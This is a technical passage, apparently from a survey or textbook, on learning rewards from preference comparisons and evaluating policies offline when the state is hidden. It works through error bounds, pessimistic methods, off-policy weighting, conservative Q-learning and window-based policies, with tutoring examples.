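Zolnouri and Cayci summarise this variation in the matrix $\tilde\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tilde x_i \tilde x_i^\top$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\tilde x_i$ is the feature difference computed with the learned tables. If $v$ is the error in the weights, they measure its size as

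$$\|v\|_{\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I} = \sqrt{v^\top(\tilde\Sigma + \zeta I)\,v}.$$

The term $v^\top\tilde\Sigma v$ is the average squared error in the predicted reward difference between the two items in a logged pair. The constant $\zeta$ adds a minimum penalty for errors in every direction, including those in which the paired items never differ.

Suppose the regularised matrix $\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I$ has an eigenvalue of 1 for the pace of a lesson and 0.01 for the amount of praise. A total error of 0.1 then allows the weight on pace to be wrong by 0.1, or the weight on praise to be wrong by 1.0. The error in the praise weight hardly affects predictions about the logged pairs, but it could make the estimated reward badly wrong for a learned policy that uses much more praise than the logged tutors did.

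### Three sources of error

Zolnouri and Cayci's Theorem 6.9 bounds this error for the weights $\tilde\mu$ that the algorithm returns. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a session, $d$ the number of features, $B_r$ the largest length of a feature list and $\varepsilon$ a bound on the average belief error in every session. With high probability, $\|\tilde\mu-\mu^\star\|_{\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I}$ is at most the sum of these terms:

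| Source | Size |
|---|---|
| Sampling | $\dfrac{2}{\rho}\sqrt{\dfrac{c}{(c-1)N}}\;\sqrt{d\log\!\Big(1+\dfrac{4T^2B_r^2}{\zeta d}\Big)+2\log\dfrac{1}{\delta}}$ |
| Model mismatch | $\dfrac{8TB_r\,\varepsilon}{\rho\sqrt{\zeta}}\Big(1+\dfrac{TB_rR}{2}\Big)$ |
| Regularisation | $2R\sqrt{\zeta}$ |

Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability of an unlucky set of labels, $c$ is any number above 1, and $\zeta = 16\,c\,T^2B_r^2\,\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon)$. The curvature constant $\rho$ is the least information that a comparison can provide about its reward difference:

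$$\rho = \frac{1}{2+e^{2TB_rR}+e^{-2TB_rR}}.$$

The sampling term comes from the randomness of the labels. With the true weights and correct features, the gaps between labels and predicted probabilities average to zero, so their effect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

This property fails when the beliefs are wrong. Wrong beliefs can shift a pair's feature difference by up to $4TB_r\varepsilon$, and the errors need not cancel, because the same faulty model processes every pair. Wrong beliefs also distort $\tilde\Sigma$, so Zolnouri and Cayci set $\zeta$ above the largest distortion that the belief error could cause, which accounts for the regularisation term.

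More labels therefore reduce only the sampling term. They also slightly raise the bound on the belief error, because that bound has to hold for all $2N$ sessions at once and contains $\log N$. A better hidden-state model reduces the other two terms, but slowly. Both are roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so halving them requires reducing the belief error to about a quarter of its value.

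### The bound in numbers

With sessions of 10 steps, a feature bound of 0.1 and a reward radius of 1, $\rho$ is about 0.105. With 100 steps, it falls to about $2\times10^{-9}$, and the bound is useless. Two 100-step sessions can differ by 20 points of reward, in which case the rater prefers the better one with odds of nearly 500 million to 1. The rater would also almost always prefer the better session if the gap were 15 points, so the labels can't distinguish the two gaps. The value of $\rho$ is a worst case, and a log of closely matched sessions would be much more informative.

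The 10-step case also has problems. The table uses a belief error of 0.05, five features, $c = 1.05$ and a 95 per cent probability for the sampling term.

| Comparisons | Sampling | Mismatch | Regularisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.4 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 16.3 |
| 50,000 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 8.0 |

The true and estimated weights both lie within radius 1, so they are at most 2 apart. Feature differences have length at most 2, so the eigenvalues of $\tilde\Sigma$ are at most 4. With $\zeta = 0.88$, the largest possible error is therefore $2\sqrt{4.88}$, or about 4.4, so a bound of 8 excludes no possible error, even with unlimited labels.

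Changing $\zeta$ would not help. The largest possible error, $2\sqrt{4+\zeta}$, exceeds the regularisation term by less than $4/\sqrt{\zeta}$, while the mismatch term is $5.7/\sqrt{\zeta}$. In this setting, the bound can rule anything out only if the belief error is below 0.035, or below about 0.013 with $c = 1.05$.

The filter theorem can certify such small errors only in long sessions. With 1,000 pairs at the 95 per cent level, its bound would fall below 0.035 only after about 400 steps per session, even if the model were almost perfect and the hidden state did not depend on earlier states. With the tutor's $\alpha$ of 0.84, it would take about 22,000 steps. Longer sessions also make $\rho$ fall sharply unless the reward per step shrinks to match. The theorem still shows how belief errors spread to the reward, but it can't certify a reward learned from typical tutoring sessions.

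### The reward experiment

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the reward estimator in a simulation with 20 hidden states, five actions, five reward features and sessions of 10 steps. They varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000 and the belief error from 0.05 to 0.30, and reported medians over 100 trials. They generated the labels from the correct features but gave the learner perturbed versions of those features.

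The estimation error fell as the number of comparisons grew, and it was generally larger when the belief error was larger. It stayed below the theoretical bound, but this was inevitable because every belief error in the experiment was above 0.035, where the bound exceeds the largest estimation error the constraint allows.

Part of the effect of the belief error comes from how the experiment measures accuracy. Raising the belief error from 0.05 to 0.30 raises $\zeta$ from 0.88 to 6.6, so the same mistake in the weights produces a larger measured error. Zolnouri and Cayci also report the ordinary distance between the true and estimated weights. This distance shows the same broad pattern, but the curves for different belief errors sometimes cross.

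The experiment disturbs the features directly, without estimating a hidden-state model or running a filter. This tests the reward estimator in isolation, but a real filter's errors would depend on the history. For example, if the tutor gives too much weight to the signs it observes, its error is larger after an unexpected silence than after a nod, and that error could correlate with the behaviour that raters dislike.

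### Pessimism about rarely compared features

Even with correct features, a policy that maximises the estimated reward may exploit errors in that estimate. Suppose raters have compared two teaching styles thousands of times, but have compared a third only once, with the better of those two. If the third style's true reward is one point lower, there is a 27 per cent chance that the rater preferred it. If the rater did, the maximum likelihood fit would rank it first. More comparisons between the other two styles would not reduce that chance.

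Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist at any sample size. They construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the log. Their remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest reward that is still compatible with the labels. If $\bar f_\pi$ is the average feature list under policy $\pi$, its pessimistic score is

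$$(\bar f_\pi - v)^\top\hat\mu \;-\; w\,\big\|(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar f_\pi - v)\big\|,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated weight vector, $\Sigma$ is the matrix of feature differences computed from the correct features, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $w$ is the error bound for the weights. The reference list $v$ is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences. For example, if two actions have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0), no comparison between them can reveal the weight on the first feature. Subtracting (1, 0) from both removes that feature from the score. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data as the reference.

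With eigenvalues of 1 for pace and 0.01 for praise, and an error bound of 0.1, a policy's score drops by 0.1 if it moves one unit from the reference in pace and by 1.0 if it moves one unit in praise. If the estimated rewards of these two policies are 0.5 and 0.9, their pessimistic scores are 0.4 and −0.1, so the learner chooses the policy that changes pace.

With this method, the loss in the four-action problem shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. In general, the guarantee requires the log to cover the features of the best policy, or of whatever policy the learner wants to match, but not those of every possible policy. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

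Their analysis assumes that the learner knows the features exactly. With beliefs from a learned model, $w$ would also have to cover the mismatch and regularisation terms of Theorem 6.9. In the 10-step example, $w$ would then be about 8. Every permitted set of weights would be compatible with the log, and the score would be so pessimistic that the labels would not affect it.

Confidence sets are hard to compute for large neural networks. Chi and colleagues describe an alternative by Cen and others, which adds a penalty to the reward fit. Among rewards that explain the labels about equally well, the penalty favours those under which the best policy earns little. Adding a constant to the reward would change this penalty without affecting the labels, so the method fixes the average reward at zero under a chosen reference distribution. With linear rewards and sufficient coverage, the loss again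 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

A learner can also skip the reward model and fit a policy directly to the comparisons, as direct preference optimization does, but it still needs coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a coverage-dependent lower bound on the worst-case error of every purely offline preference method, including direct preference optimization. If another language model wrote the logged answers, the relevant coverage is that model's.

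### One label for a whole session

A comparison between sessions doesn't identify the step that made one of them better. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate what this costs when the log records the full state. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $n$ the number of labelled sessions. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the best policy and the behaviour policy take any given action in any given state at the same step. If each session has one noisy score for its total reward, their pessimistic algorithm loses at most about

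$$H^2\sqrt{C/n}$$

compared with the best policy, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the length of the sessions therefore requires about 16 times as many of them for the same accuracy.

Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Their difficult example has only two actions and deterministic transitions, so the difficulty comes from combining all the rewards into one number. Logs with a separate reward for every step avoid one of the two factors of $H$.

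Comparisons between sessions give the same dependence on $H$, $C$ and $n$, up to constants from the preference model. Those constants may matter, because in Zolnouri and Cayci's bound the corresponding constant, $1/\rho$, grows exponentially with the range of total rewards.

These results assume that a session's value is the sum of its steps, but people don't always judge sessions that way. A mathematical proof with one false step fails, however good the other steps are. Ren and Xie show that if a session succeeds only when every step does, an offline learner may need on the order of $2^H$ sessions, even when the log covers individual actions well. Suppose a logger tosses a coin to choose between two actions at each of 20 steps. Each correct action appears in half the sessions, but the full correct sequence appears in only about one in a million.

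### When the rater has a hidden state

Raters may also react to a session in ways that depend on its order. A reader who is irritated by an early mistake may judge everything after it more harshly. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, model such reactions as internal states of the rater, for example frustration or confidence that a text is becoming coherent. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

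In their model, the learner observes the state of the environment but not the rater's internal state, which can depend on everything earlier in the session. Zolnouri and Cayci study the opposite case, in which the environment's state is hidden and the rater follows a fixed rule. A tutoring log could involve both problems. The belief filter would track whether the student understands, but a reward based on that belief alone would not account for the rater's growing irritation.

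Kausik and colleagues prove that a policy without memory can keep losing reward in every session, no matter how long it trains. One solution is to treat the whole history as the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the session. Their algorithms lessen this problem by learning the ordinary transitions separately from the history-dependent reward.

They illustrate the value of intermediate feedback with a combination lock that has $H$ digits and $A$ options for each. If the lock may click after each correct digit, a learner can solve it one digit at a time, and their measure of difficulty is $A$. If feedback comes only at the end, the difficulty is about $A^H$. The algorithms choose new sessions in response to earlier feedback, so their guarantees don't apply to a fixed log. An offline learner can benefit from intermediate feedback only if raters have already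 provided it.

### Raters under strain

A rater's state may also depend on working conditions rather than the session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may begin to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction $q$ of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their probability of preferring one answer by $\Delta$, the overall probability of preferring that answer rises by $q\Delta$. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

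In one of their illustrations, 20 per cent of the labels shift by 15 percentage points. This turns an even preference into a 53 per cent preference, which the Bradley–Terry fit converts to a reward advantage of 0.12. Training a language model on the reward can amplify the advantage. A common method penalises departures from the original model with a strength $\lambda$, and at its optimum the odds of the favoured answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is about 3.3 when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

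Shared conditions also make the bias harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The standard error for an evenly split preference is then about 7 percentage points, more than twice the 3-point shift. With 1,000 independent raters, it would be 1.6 points.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, and their numbers are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they have no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels. If a log includes rater identities and times, an analyst can check whether preferences drift during a shift, or change together across raters when the workload changes. Either pattern would support the hypothesis only if it remained after accounting for changes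 in topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

They also propose an audit for models whose preference data are private. An auditor would collect at least five responses to each of 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, then measure features such as how soon a response validates the user's feelings and how much validation it gives before suggesting help. If the hypothesis is right, these measures should increase markedly on prompts about distress and change little on neutral ones. They plan a pilot on three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, a publicly available language model. The pilot would test the measurements, but identifying the cause of any difference would require data on individual raters or a controlled experiment.

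Theorem 6.9 assumes that a single fixed reward generated all the labels, so it doesn't cover this bias. Testing the learned reward on held-out comparisons made by the same raters under the same conditions wouldn't reveal the bias either.

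## Valuing and choosing a new policy from the old log

Once a learner has estimated a reward, off-policy evaluation predicts how much of it a new policy would earn, using sessions that a different policy produced. The methods below assume that the log satisfies sequential ignorability; confounded logs need the corrections described earlier.

### Reweighting logged sessions

Importance weighting gives more influence to the logged sessions that the new policy would have produced more often. Only the action probabilities in a session's likelihood depend on the policy, so the ratio between the session's probability under the new policy $\pi$ and under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is

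$$w = \prod_{k=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid h_k)}.$$

The hidden states have dropped out, so the learner needs no model of them. Multiplying each session's total reward $R$ by its weight and averaging over the log gives the new policy's value, because

$$\sum_{\text{sessions}} p_b\, w\, R = \sum_{\text{sessions}} p_\pi\, R,$$

where $p_b$ and $p_\pi$ are the session's probabilities under the two policies. The estimate is unbiased if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new policy would take.

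An unbiased estimate can still be useless if few logged sessions match the new policy. Suppose the logger chose between explaining and advancing with equal probability at each step, and the new policy always explains. The ratio at each step is 2 if the logger explained and 0 if it advanced. Over ten steps, an average of one session in 1,024 matches the new policy, and its weight is 1,024. A log of 1,000 sessions has a 38 per cent chance of containing no match, which makes the estimate zero however good the new policy is.

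When the policy changes less, the average squared weight grows more slowly, but still exponentially with the number of steps. If the old policy explains with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6, the average is about 1.5 after ten steps and 50 after a hundred. The number of sessions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this average.

Two refinements help. A reward can't depend on later actions, so the learner can weight each reward by only the ratios up to that step. It can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions, which introduces a small bias but stops the estimate from jumping with the number of matches. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, tested 33 evaluation methods in eight simulated environments. Among the four that used only importance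 weights, the one with both refinements tended to do best.

### Weighting only the recent past

If a student's present state hardly depends on what the tutor did an hour ago, there is little point in correcting for those actions. Hu and Wager (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, use this idea to shorten the product. Their partial-history estimator weights the reward at time $t$ by the ratios for the current action and the $k$ actions before it:

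$$\hat V_k = \text{average over sessions and times of } \left[\prod_{j=0}^{k} \frac{\pi(a_{t-j} \mid o_{t-j})}{\pi_b(a_{t-j} \mid o_{t-j})}\right] r_t.$$

With the coin-tossing logger and a window of three ratios, the largest weight is 8, and one in eight three-action stretches matches the new policy. The estimate now describes a student taught by the logger until three steps ago and by the new policy since then. This biases the estimate, and a longer window reduces the bias but raises the variance.

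The tutoring example shows both effects. Suppose sessions last ten steps, half the students follow at the start, and the learner wants to know how often students would nod at the end if the tutor always explained. The true answer is 62.9 per cent, but only 50 per cent nod at the end of the logged sessions. The table gives errors, in percentage points, for estimates that use only the last sign of each session. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance.

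| Ratios in the product | Largest weight | Bias | Typical error, 1,000 sessions | Typical error, 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 80 | 8.0 |

Two ratios are best for the smaller log and three for the larger one. Each extra ratio multiplies the bias by 0.3 because, under either action, the probability of following at the next step is only 0.3 higher for a student who is following now than for a confused one. Each step therefore removes 70 per cent of the difference that the logger's earlier actions made, a process called mixing.

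Hu and Wager saw the same pattern in a simulation with 300 steps per person, where the logging policy chose each action by coin toss. As the number of people rose from 100 to 900, the best window grew from four ratios to six.

The best window length depends on how fast the system mixes, which the learner rarely knows. One proposed rule is to compute an estimate and a confidence interval for every window length, then start from the longest window and shorten it as long as all the intervals so far share a common point. When a shorter window's interval no longer shares a point with all the earlier ones, its bias is probably too large. In the simulation, this rule came close to the error of the best fixed window.

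### How much harder the hidden state makes evaluation

Hu and Wager describe mixing by a time $t_0$, such that the distance between any two distributions of the full situation, hidden part included, shrinks by at least the factor $e^{-1/t_0}$ per step. They describe the difference between the policies by a number $\zeta$, such that no single ratio exceeds $e^{\zeta}$. Apart from constants and a smaller term, the mean squared error for $n$ people observed over $T$ steps is at most

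$$e^{-2k/t_0} + \frac{e^{\zeta k}}{n(T-k)}.$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The window that balances them grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and the error then shrinks in proportion to

$$(nT)^{-2/(t_0\zeta+2)}.$$

An ordinary average would have an exponent of −1, so four times as much data would halve the typical error. For the tutor that always explains, $t_0$ is 0.83 and $\zeta$ is 0.69, which gives an exponent of −0.78. Halving the error then takes about six times as much data. For the student whose state persists with probability 0.99, $t_0$ is about 50, and halving the guaranteed error would take about 85 billion times as much data.

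These figures apply to the people in the log. If people respond differently to the same policy, an estimate for the wider population has an additional error that depends only on how many people the log contains, so longer sessions don't reduce it.

A matching lower bound shows that no other estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case. The proof uses a system in which each person is on a hidden rung of a ladder. Treatment usually moves a person up one rung, and a single missed treatment sends them back to the bottom. The new policy always treats, so it keeps people near the top, while the logger treats at random and rarely gets them there. Two versions of the system differ only in whether the top rung is good or bad. If the top is ten rungs up and the logger treats half the time, people in the log are there 1,024 times less often than under the new policy. The log therefore contains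 little information about whether the top rung is good or bad, which determines the new policy's value.

Usual results for fully observed problems give an exponent of −1, but they assume that the log visits every state reasonably often compared with the new policy, and the ladder violates this assumption. Hu and Wager therefore compare hidden and visible states within one class of systems, those with a reset state that the process can enter from anywhere at any step. When the learner observes the state, the exponent becomes $-2/(t_0\zeta+1)$, or −1 if that is slower. If $t_0\zeta$ is 2, halving the error takes 8 times as much data when the state is visible and 16 times when it is hidden. Hiding the state can therefore slow learning even when the underlying system is the same, though this is proved only for this restricted class. The hidden-state problem is still easier than evaluation without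 any assumption about the dynamics, where the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the session.

### Mixing is not filter stability

Mixing means that students who started differently become equally likely to follow after enough steps under one policy. Filter stability concerns beliefs about a student rather than the student's actual situation. It means that two different starting beliefs converge as both are updated with the same recorded actions and signs.

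A filter's starting belief can quickly stop affecting its estimates, even in a system that mixes slowly. If the student's state persisted with probability 0.99 at each step and every sign were correct, one sign would correct any starting belief that gave the true state a nonzero probability. The tutor's earlier actions would still affect the student for dozens of steps.

The reverse can also happen. Imagine a counter on a ring of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, that at each step either stays put or moves to the next square, with equal probability. An observer sees only whether the square's number is odd or even. After many steps the counter is equally likely to be anywhere. But the observer sees every move, so an initial doubt between squares 1 and 3 never goes away, and two filters that start with different odds on those squares keep them forever. (This counter mixes over two steps but not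 over one, as Hu and Wager's assumption would require.)

Mixing also depends on how the policy reacts to signs. For a fixed action, the student's present state changes the tutor's prediction by 0.3. If the tutor instead advances after a nod and explains after silence, a confused student who nods has a 0.2 chance of following next, while a student who is following but silent has a 0.8 chance. The guaranteed factor per step is then the difference, 0.6, even though the transition table and its overlap coefficient are the same.

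### Replacing the hidden state with later signs

In a fully observed problem, a learner can avoid long products of ratios by estimating a value function, the expected future reward from each state. When the state is hidden, the learner can't look up its value. *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) replaces the value function with a function $g$ of the observations that come next in the log. The average of $g$ over the futures that follow a hidden state must equal the new policy's value from that state.

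Suppose the new policy is worth 5 points from a student who follows and 2 from a confused one. Scoring a nod as 6 and silence as 1 then works, because 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5 and 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The learner doesn't know the 5 and the 2, so it searches for a $g$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\omega\,(r + \beta\, g(F')) - g(F) \,\big|\, H\,\big] = 0.$$

Here $H$ is a stretch of earlier history, $F$ is the future from the present observation on, $F'$ is the future one step later, $\beta$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\omega$ is the single-step action ratio. The equation compares the value now with the reward plus the value at the next step.

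The histories must lead to different enough beliefs. Suppose a candidate $g$ has an average error of $x$ for students who follow and $y$ for confused ones. Two histories that give beliefs of 0.93 and 0.55 that the student follows, like Ana's and Ben's, require $0.93x + 0.07y = 0$ and $0.55x + 0.45y = 0$, so both errors must be zero. With only one of these histories, nonzero errors could cancel.

*On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) shows that natural choices of $g$ may take exponentially large values, much as the long products can. Uninformative signs make this worse. If signs were right only 51 per cent of the time, the tutor would need scores of 78.5 and −71.5 to represent the values 5 and 2, and small sampling errors would swamp the estimate.

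They therefore introduce two forms of coverage. Outcome coverage requires the logged futures to be informative enough about the values of the hidden states, which keeps $g$ small. Belief coverage requires the beliefs in the log to span the average belief under the new policy. If the state could be determined exactly from the history, one version of belief coverage would reduce to the largest ratio, across states, of how often the new policy visits a state to how often the old policy does. Under the tutor that always explains, 71 per cent of students eventually follow, against 50 per cent in the coin-toss log, so the ratio is 1.43. By comparison, the corresponding weight for ten whole steps was 1,024.

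These guarantees apply to policies that react only to the current observation. A tutor that acts on its belief reacts to the whole history, and Zhang and Jiang (2025) prove in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* that this makes evaluation much harder. Their negative result covers every method that checks the new policy's choices only on histories in the log. If each session has 20 choices between two actions, there are about a million possible sequences, and a log of 1,000 sessions contains at most 1,000 of them. Such a method cannot distinguish two policies that agree on all the logged histories, even if they behave very differently elsewhere.

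Fitting a hidden-state model avoids this obstacle, because the learner can simulate the new policy on histories that never occurred. Zhang and Jiang (2025) prove that, given sufficient coverage, fitting the model by maximum likelihood and then simulating needs only a polynomial amount of data if either each single observation carries information about the hidden state, as the tutor's signs do, or the logger reacted only to the current observation. If the logger used the whole history and only long sequences of observations are informative, the question is open, and they conjecture that the problem is intractable.

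The proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates. Voloshin and colleagues found that model-based evaluation did well on small problems with plenty of data. It was often among the worst direct methods in complex problems, where errors in the modeled transitions compounded over long sessions. In their one task with a hidden state, the best methods were hybrids, which start from a fitted value and use importance weights to correct its errors. That task lasted at most eight steps, so the weights had little time to grow.

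### Why unlogged actions look attractive

Evaluating one policy is easier than choosing the best of many, because the choice favours policies whose values the learner has overestimated. Suppose the tutor can choose among eight exercises, each truly worth 5 points, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be one point too high or too low. At least one exercise is overestimated with probability 255/256, so the tutor will almost certainly pick an exercise estimated at 6 points.

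The error also spreads backwards to earlier actions, because many algorithms estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If each step adds an overestimate of one point and the discount is 0.9, the total overestimate approaches $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ points.

Shurui Liu explains in the course notes *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that overestimated action values are a worse problem with a fixed log, because the learner can't correct them by trying the actions, as an online learner would. The errors are largest for the actions with the least data. The main responses are to stay close to the logged actions or to lower the estimated value of actions with little data.

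### Staying close to the behaviour policy

Copying the logger would avoid unlogged actions, but it couldn't reliably do better than the logger. Advantage-weighted regression instead copies good logged actions more often than bad ones. An action's advantage $A$ is its estimated value minus the average value of the logger's actions in that situation. If the logger takes the action with probability $p(a)$, the new probability is proportional to

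$$p(a)\,e^{A(a)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how far the new policy may move from the old one. Suppose the logger explains 80 per cent of the time, for a value of 4, and advances 20 per cent of the time, for a value of 5. The average is 4.2, so the advantages are −0.2 and 0.8. With $\tau = 1$, the new policy advances 40 per cent of the time, and with $\tau = 0.2$ it does so 97 per cent of the time. An action that the logger never took keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated value.

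The values themselves may still depend on unlogged actions if the algorithm uses such actions to predict what happens next. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating any unlogged action by estimating the value of a situation from its better logged actions. It fits the value by squared error but gives more weight to actions that turn out better than the estimate. With a weight of 0.9 on actions above the estimate and 0.1 on those below, the estimate in this example is 4.69, which is closer to the better action's value than the average of 4.2 is.

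Policies learned this way can improve on every session in the log. If one session shows how to clear up a student's confusion and another shows how to teach the next topic to a student who understands, the learning algorithm can combine them. Liu contrasts this with copying only the highest-scoring sessions, which can't combine parts of the sessions it leaves out.

### Lowering the value of poorly covered actions

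Conservative Q-learning leaves the policy free but makes its value estimates pessimistic. It chooses the values $Q$ that minimise

$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}[Q(a)]\Big) + \text{prediction error},$$

where $\mu$ is a broad distribution over actions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pessimism. The first average pushes all values down and the second pushes the values of logged actions back up. If the prediction error is half the average squared error and each action has its own value, the solution lowers the ordinary estimate for action $a$ by

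$$\lambda\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{p(a)} - 1\right).$$

The penalty grows without limit as the action becomes rarer in the log. For actions more common in the log than under $\mu$, it is negative and raises the estimate slightly. In the example above, with $\mu$ giving each action half the probability:

| Strength $\lambda$ | Value of explaining | Value of advancing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | Advance |
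| 0.5 | 4.19 | 4.25 | Advance |
| 1 | 4.38 | 3.50 | Explain |

At $\lambda = 1$, the learner gives up a real improvement because its evidence comes from only a fifth of the log. Liu notes that the policy can exploit errors when pessimism is weak, and that strong pessimism makes the method a complicated way to copy the logger. It may not be possible to tell from the log alone which has happened, because checking the chosen policy again requires off-policy evaluation.

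Pessimistic reward learning, described earlier, applies the same principle to uncertain rewards. Both responses require the learner to estimate how often the log contains an action in a given situation. When the state is hidden, the situation is a whole history. In long sessions almost every history is unique, so the learner has to group histories before it can estimate coverage.

### Policies with a short memory

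A common way to group histories is to keep only the most recent actions and observations. Uehara and colleagues give as examples a program for Atari games that used the last four frames and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 using a window of 16. The learner treats each window as a fully observed state and applies an ordinary algorithm. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) describes the window's length as an explicit trade-off between accuracy and memory. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are 32 windows of two actions and three observations, and 524,288 of nine actions and ten observations.

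Filter stability limits what a short memory costs. A policy that sees only a window is in the position of a filter that started from a fixed, probably wrong belief at the beginning of the window. If the filter forgets its start quickly, the belief at the end is nearly right, and so is the choice of action. Kara and Yüksel turn this into a bound on the reward lost. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the window covers the last $N$ actions, the expected loss compared with the best policy that uses the full history is at most

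$$\frac{4\,q^N}{(1-\beta)^2},$$

where $q$ is the rate from McDonald and Yüksel's theorem, 0.48 for the tutor. With a discount of 0.9, the best conceivable total reward is 10. The bound is 10.2 for a window of five actions, which says nothing, and 0.54 for a window of nine. It concerns a window policy computed from the correct model, so the cost of learning from data comes on top.

Kara and Yüksel also show that a learner can find such a policy without a model. Q-learning repeatedly adjusts its estimate of each action's value towards the reward plus the estimated value of the best next action. It converges when it uses windows as states, and the resulting policy satisfies a bound of the same form. Convergence isn't obvious, because what follows a window depends partly on events before it.

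Jordan and Kamgarpour take the model-based route and compute the best policy for the window frequencies that they estimate by counting. If every estimated frequency is within $\varepsilon$ of its target, the policy loses at most

$$\frac{3\varepsilon}{(1-\beta)^2} + \frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\beta)^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of observations in the window and $\rho$ is the number of hidden states times the smallest transition probability times the smallest observation probability. More data reduces only the first term, down to the limit mentioned earlier. Halving it takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times in previous analyses. For the tutor, $\rho$ is just 0.08, and with a discount of 0.9 the second term falls below 1 only with 73 observations. Kara and Yüksel's bound needed nine actions because it uses the overlap of whole rows instead of the smallest entries.

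### What each result assumes about the logger

These guarantees ask different things of the policy that collected the data.

| Method | Policy that collected the data | Policy that the learner evaluates or finds |
|---|---|---|
| Full importance weighting | Known probabilities, which may depend on the recorded history | Any policy whose actions the logger sometimes takes |
| Partial-history weighting (Hu and Wager) | Known probabilities that depend only on the current observation | Reacts to the current observation |
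| Future-dependent values (Uehara and colleagues) | Depends on the current observation in the main analysis | Reacts to the current observation, or to a short window in an extension |
| Model fitting and simulation (Zhang and Jiang (2025)) | Known probabilities with a minimum for every action; may use the history if single observations are informative | May use the whole history |
| Q-learning on windows (Kara and Yüksel) | Settles into stable long-run frequencies and keeps trying every action after every window | Uses a window |
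| Counting windows (Jordan and Kamgarpour) | Chooses every action uniformly at random | Uses a window |

A randomised trial or a program that chooses partly at random can meet these conditions. The probabilities behind logged human decisions are seldom known, and a careful teacher doesn't try every action after every window.

The policy that collected the log also affects what a window implies about the hidden state. In Kara and Yüksel's result, the fixed belief at the start of the window is the long-run distribution of hidden states under that policy. Suppose the window is a single sign. In the coin-toss log, 80 per cent of students who nod are following. If the tutor always explained, the figure would be 91 per cent, and if it always advanced, 62 per cent. A policy learned from the coin-toss log would be based on the 80 per cent figure, even if it always advanced and the true figure were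 therefore 62. A longer window reduces the discrepancy. After a nod, an advance and another nod, the figure is 76 per cent for the coin-tossing tutor and 71 per cent for the one that always advances.

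## What changes when the learned policy acts

Once the learned policy is in use, its actions determine which histories the belief filter processes. The filter's error stays bounded if the model is accurate for every action the policy takes. The policy's reward is less secure, because it can fall short if the model is wrong about actions that were rare in the log, if the reward estimate is wrong about behaviour that raters hardly compared, or if a slightly wrong belief changes an action and everything that follows it.

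### The bound on belief errors still holds

Theorem 4.1 fixes the actions in advance, whereas a useful tutor reacts to its student. But the recursion in Zolnouri and Cayci's proof also holds for any given history $h_k$ and next action $a_k$. If $X_k$ is the distance between the learned and the correct belief after $k$ steps, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X_{k+1} \mid h_k, a_k] \le \alpha X_k + c.$$

The program's reason for choosing the action makes no difference, just as with a logger who reacts only to recorded signs. Averaging the inequality over the histories that the learned policy produces therefore gives the same plateau as before, $c/(1-\alpha)$.

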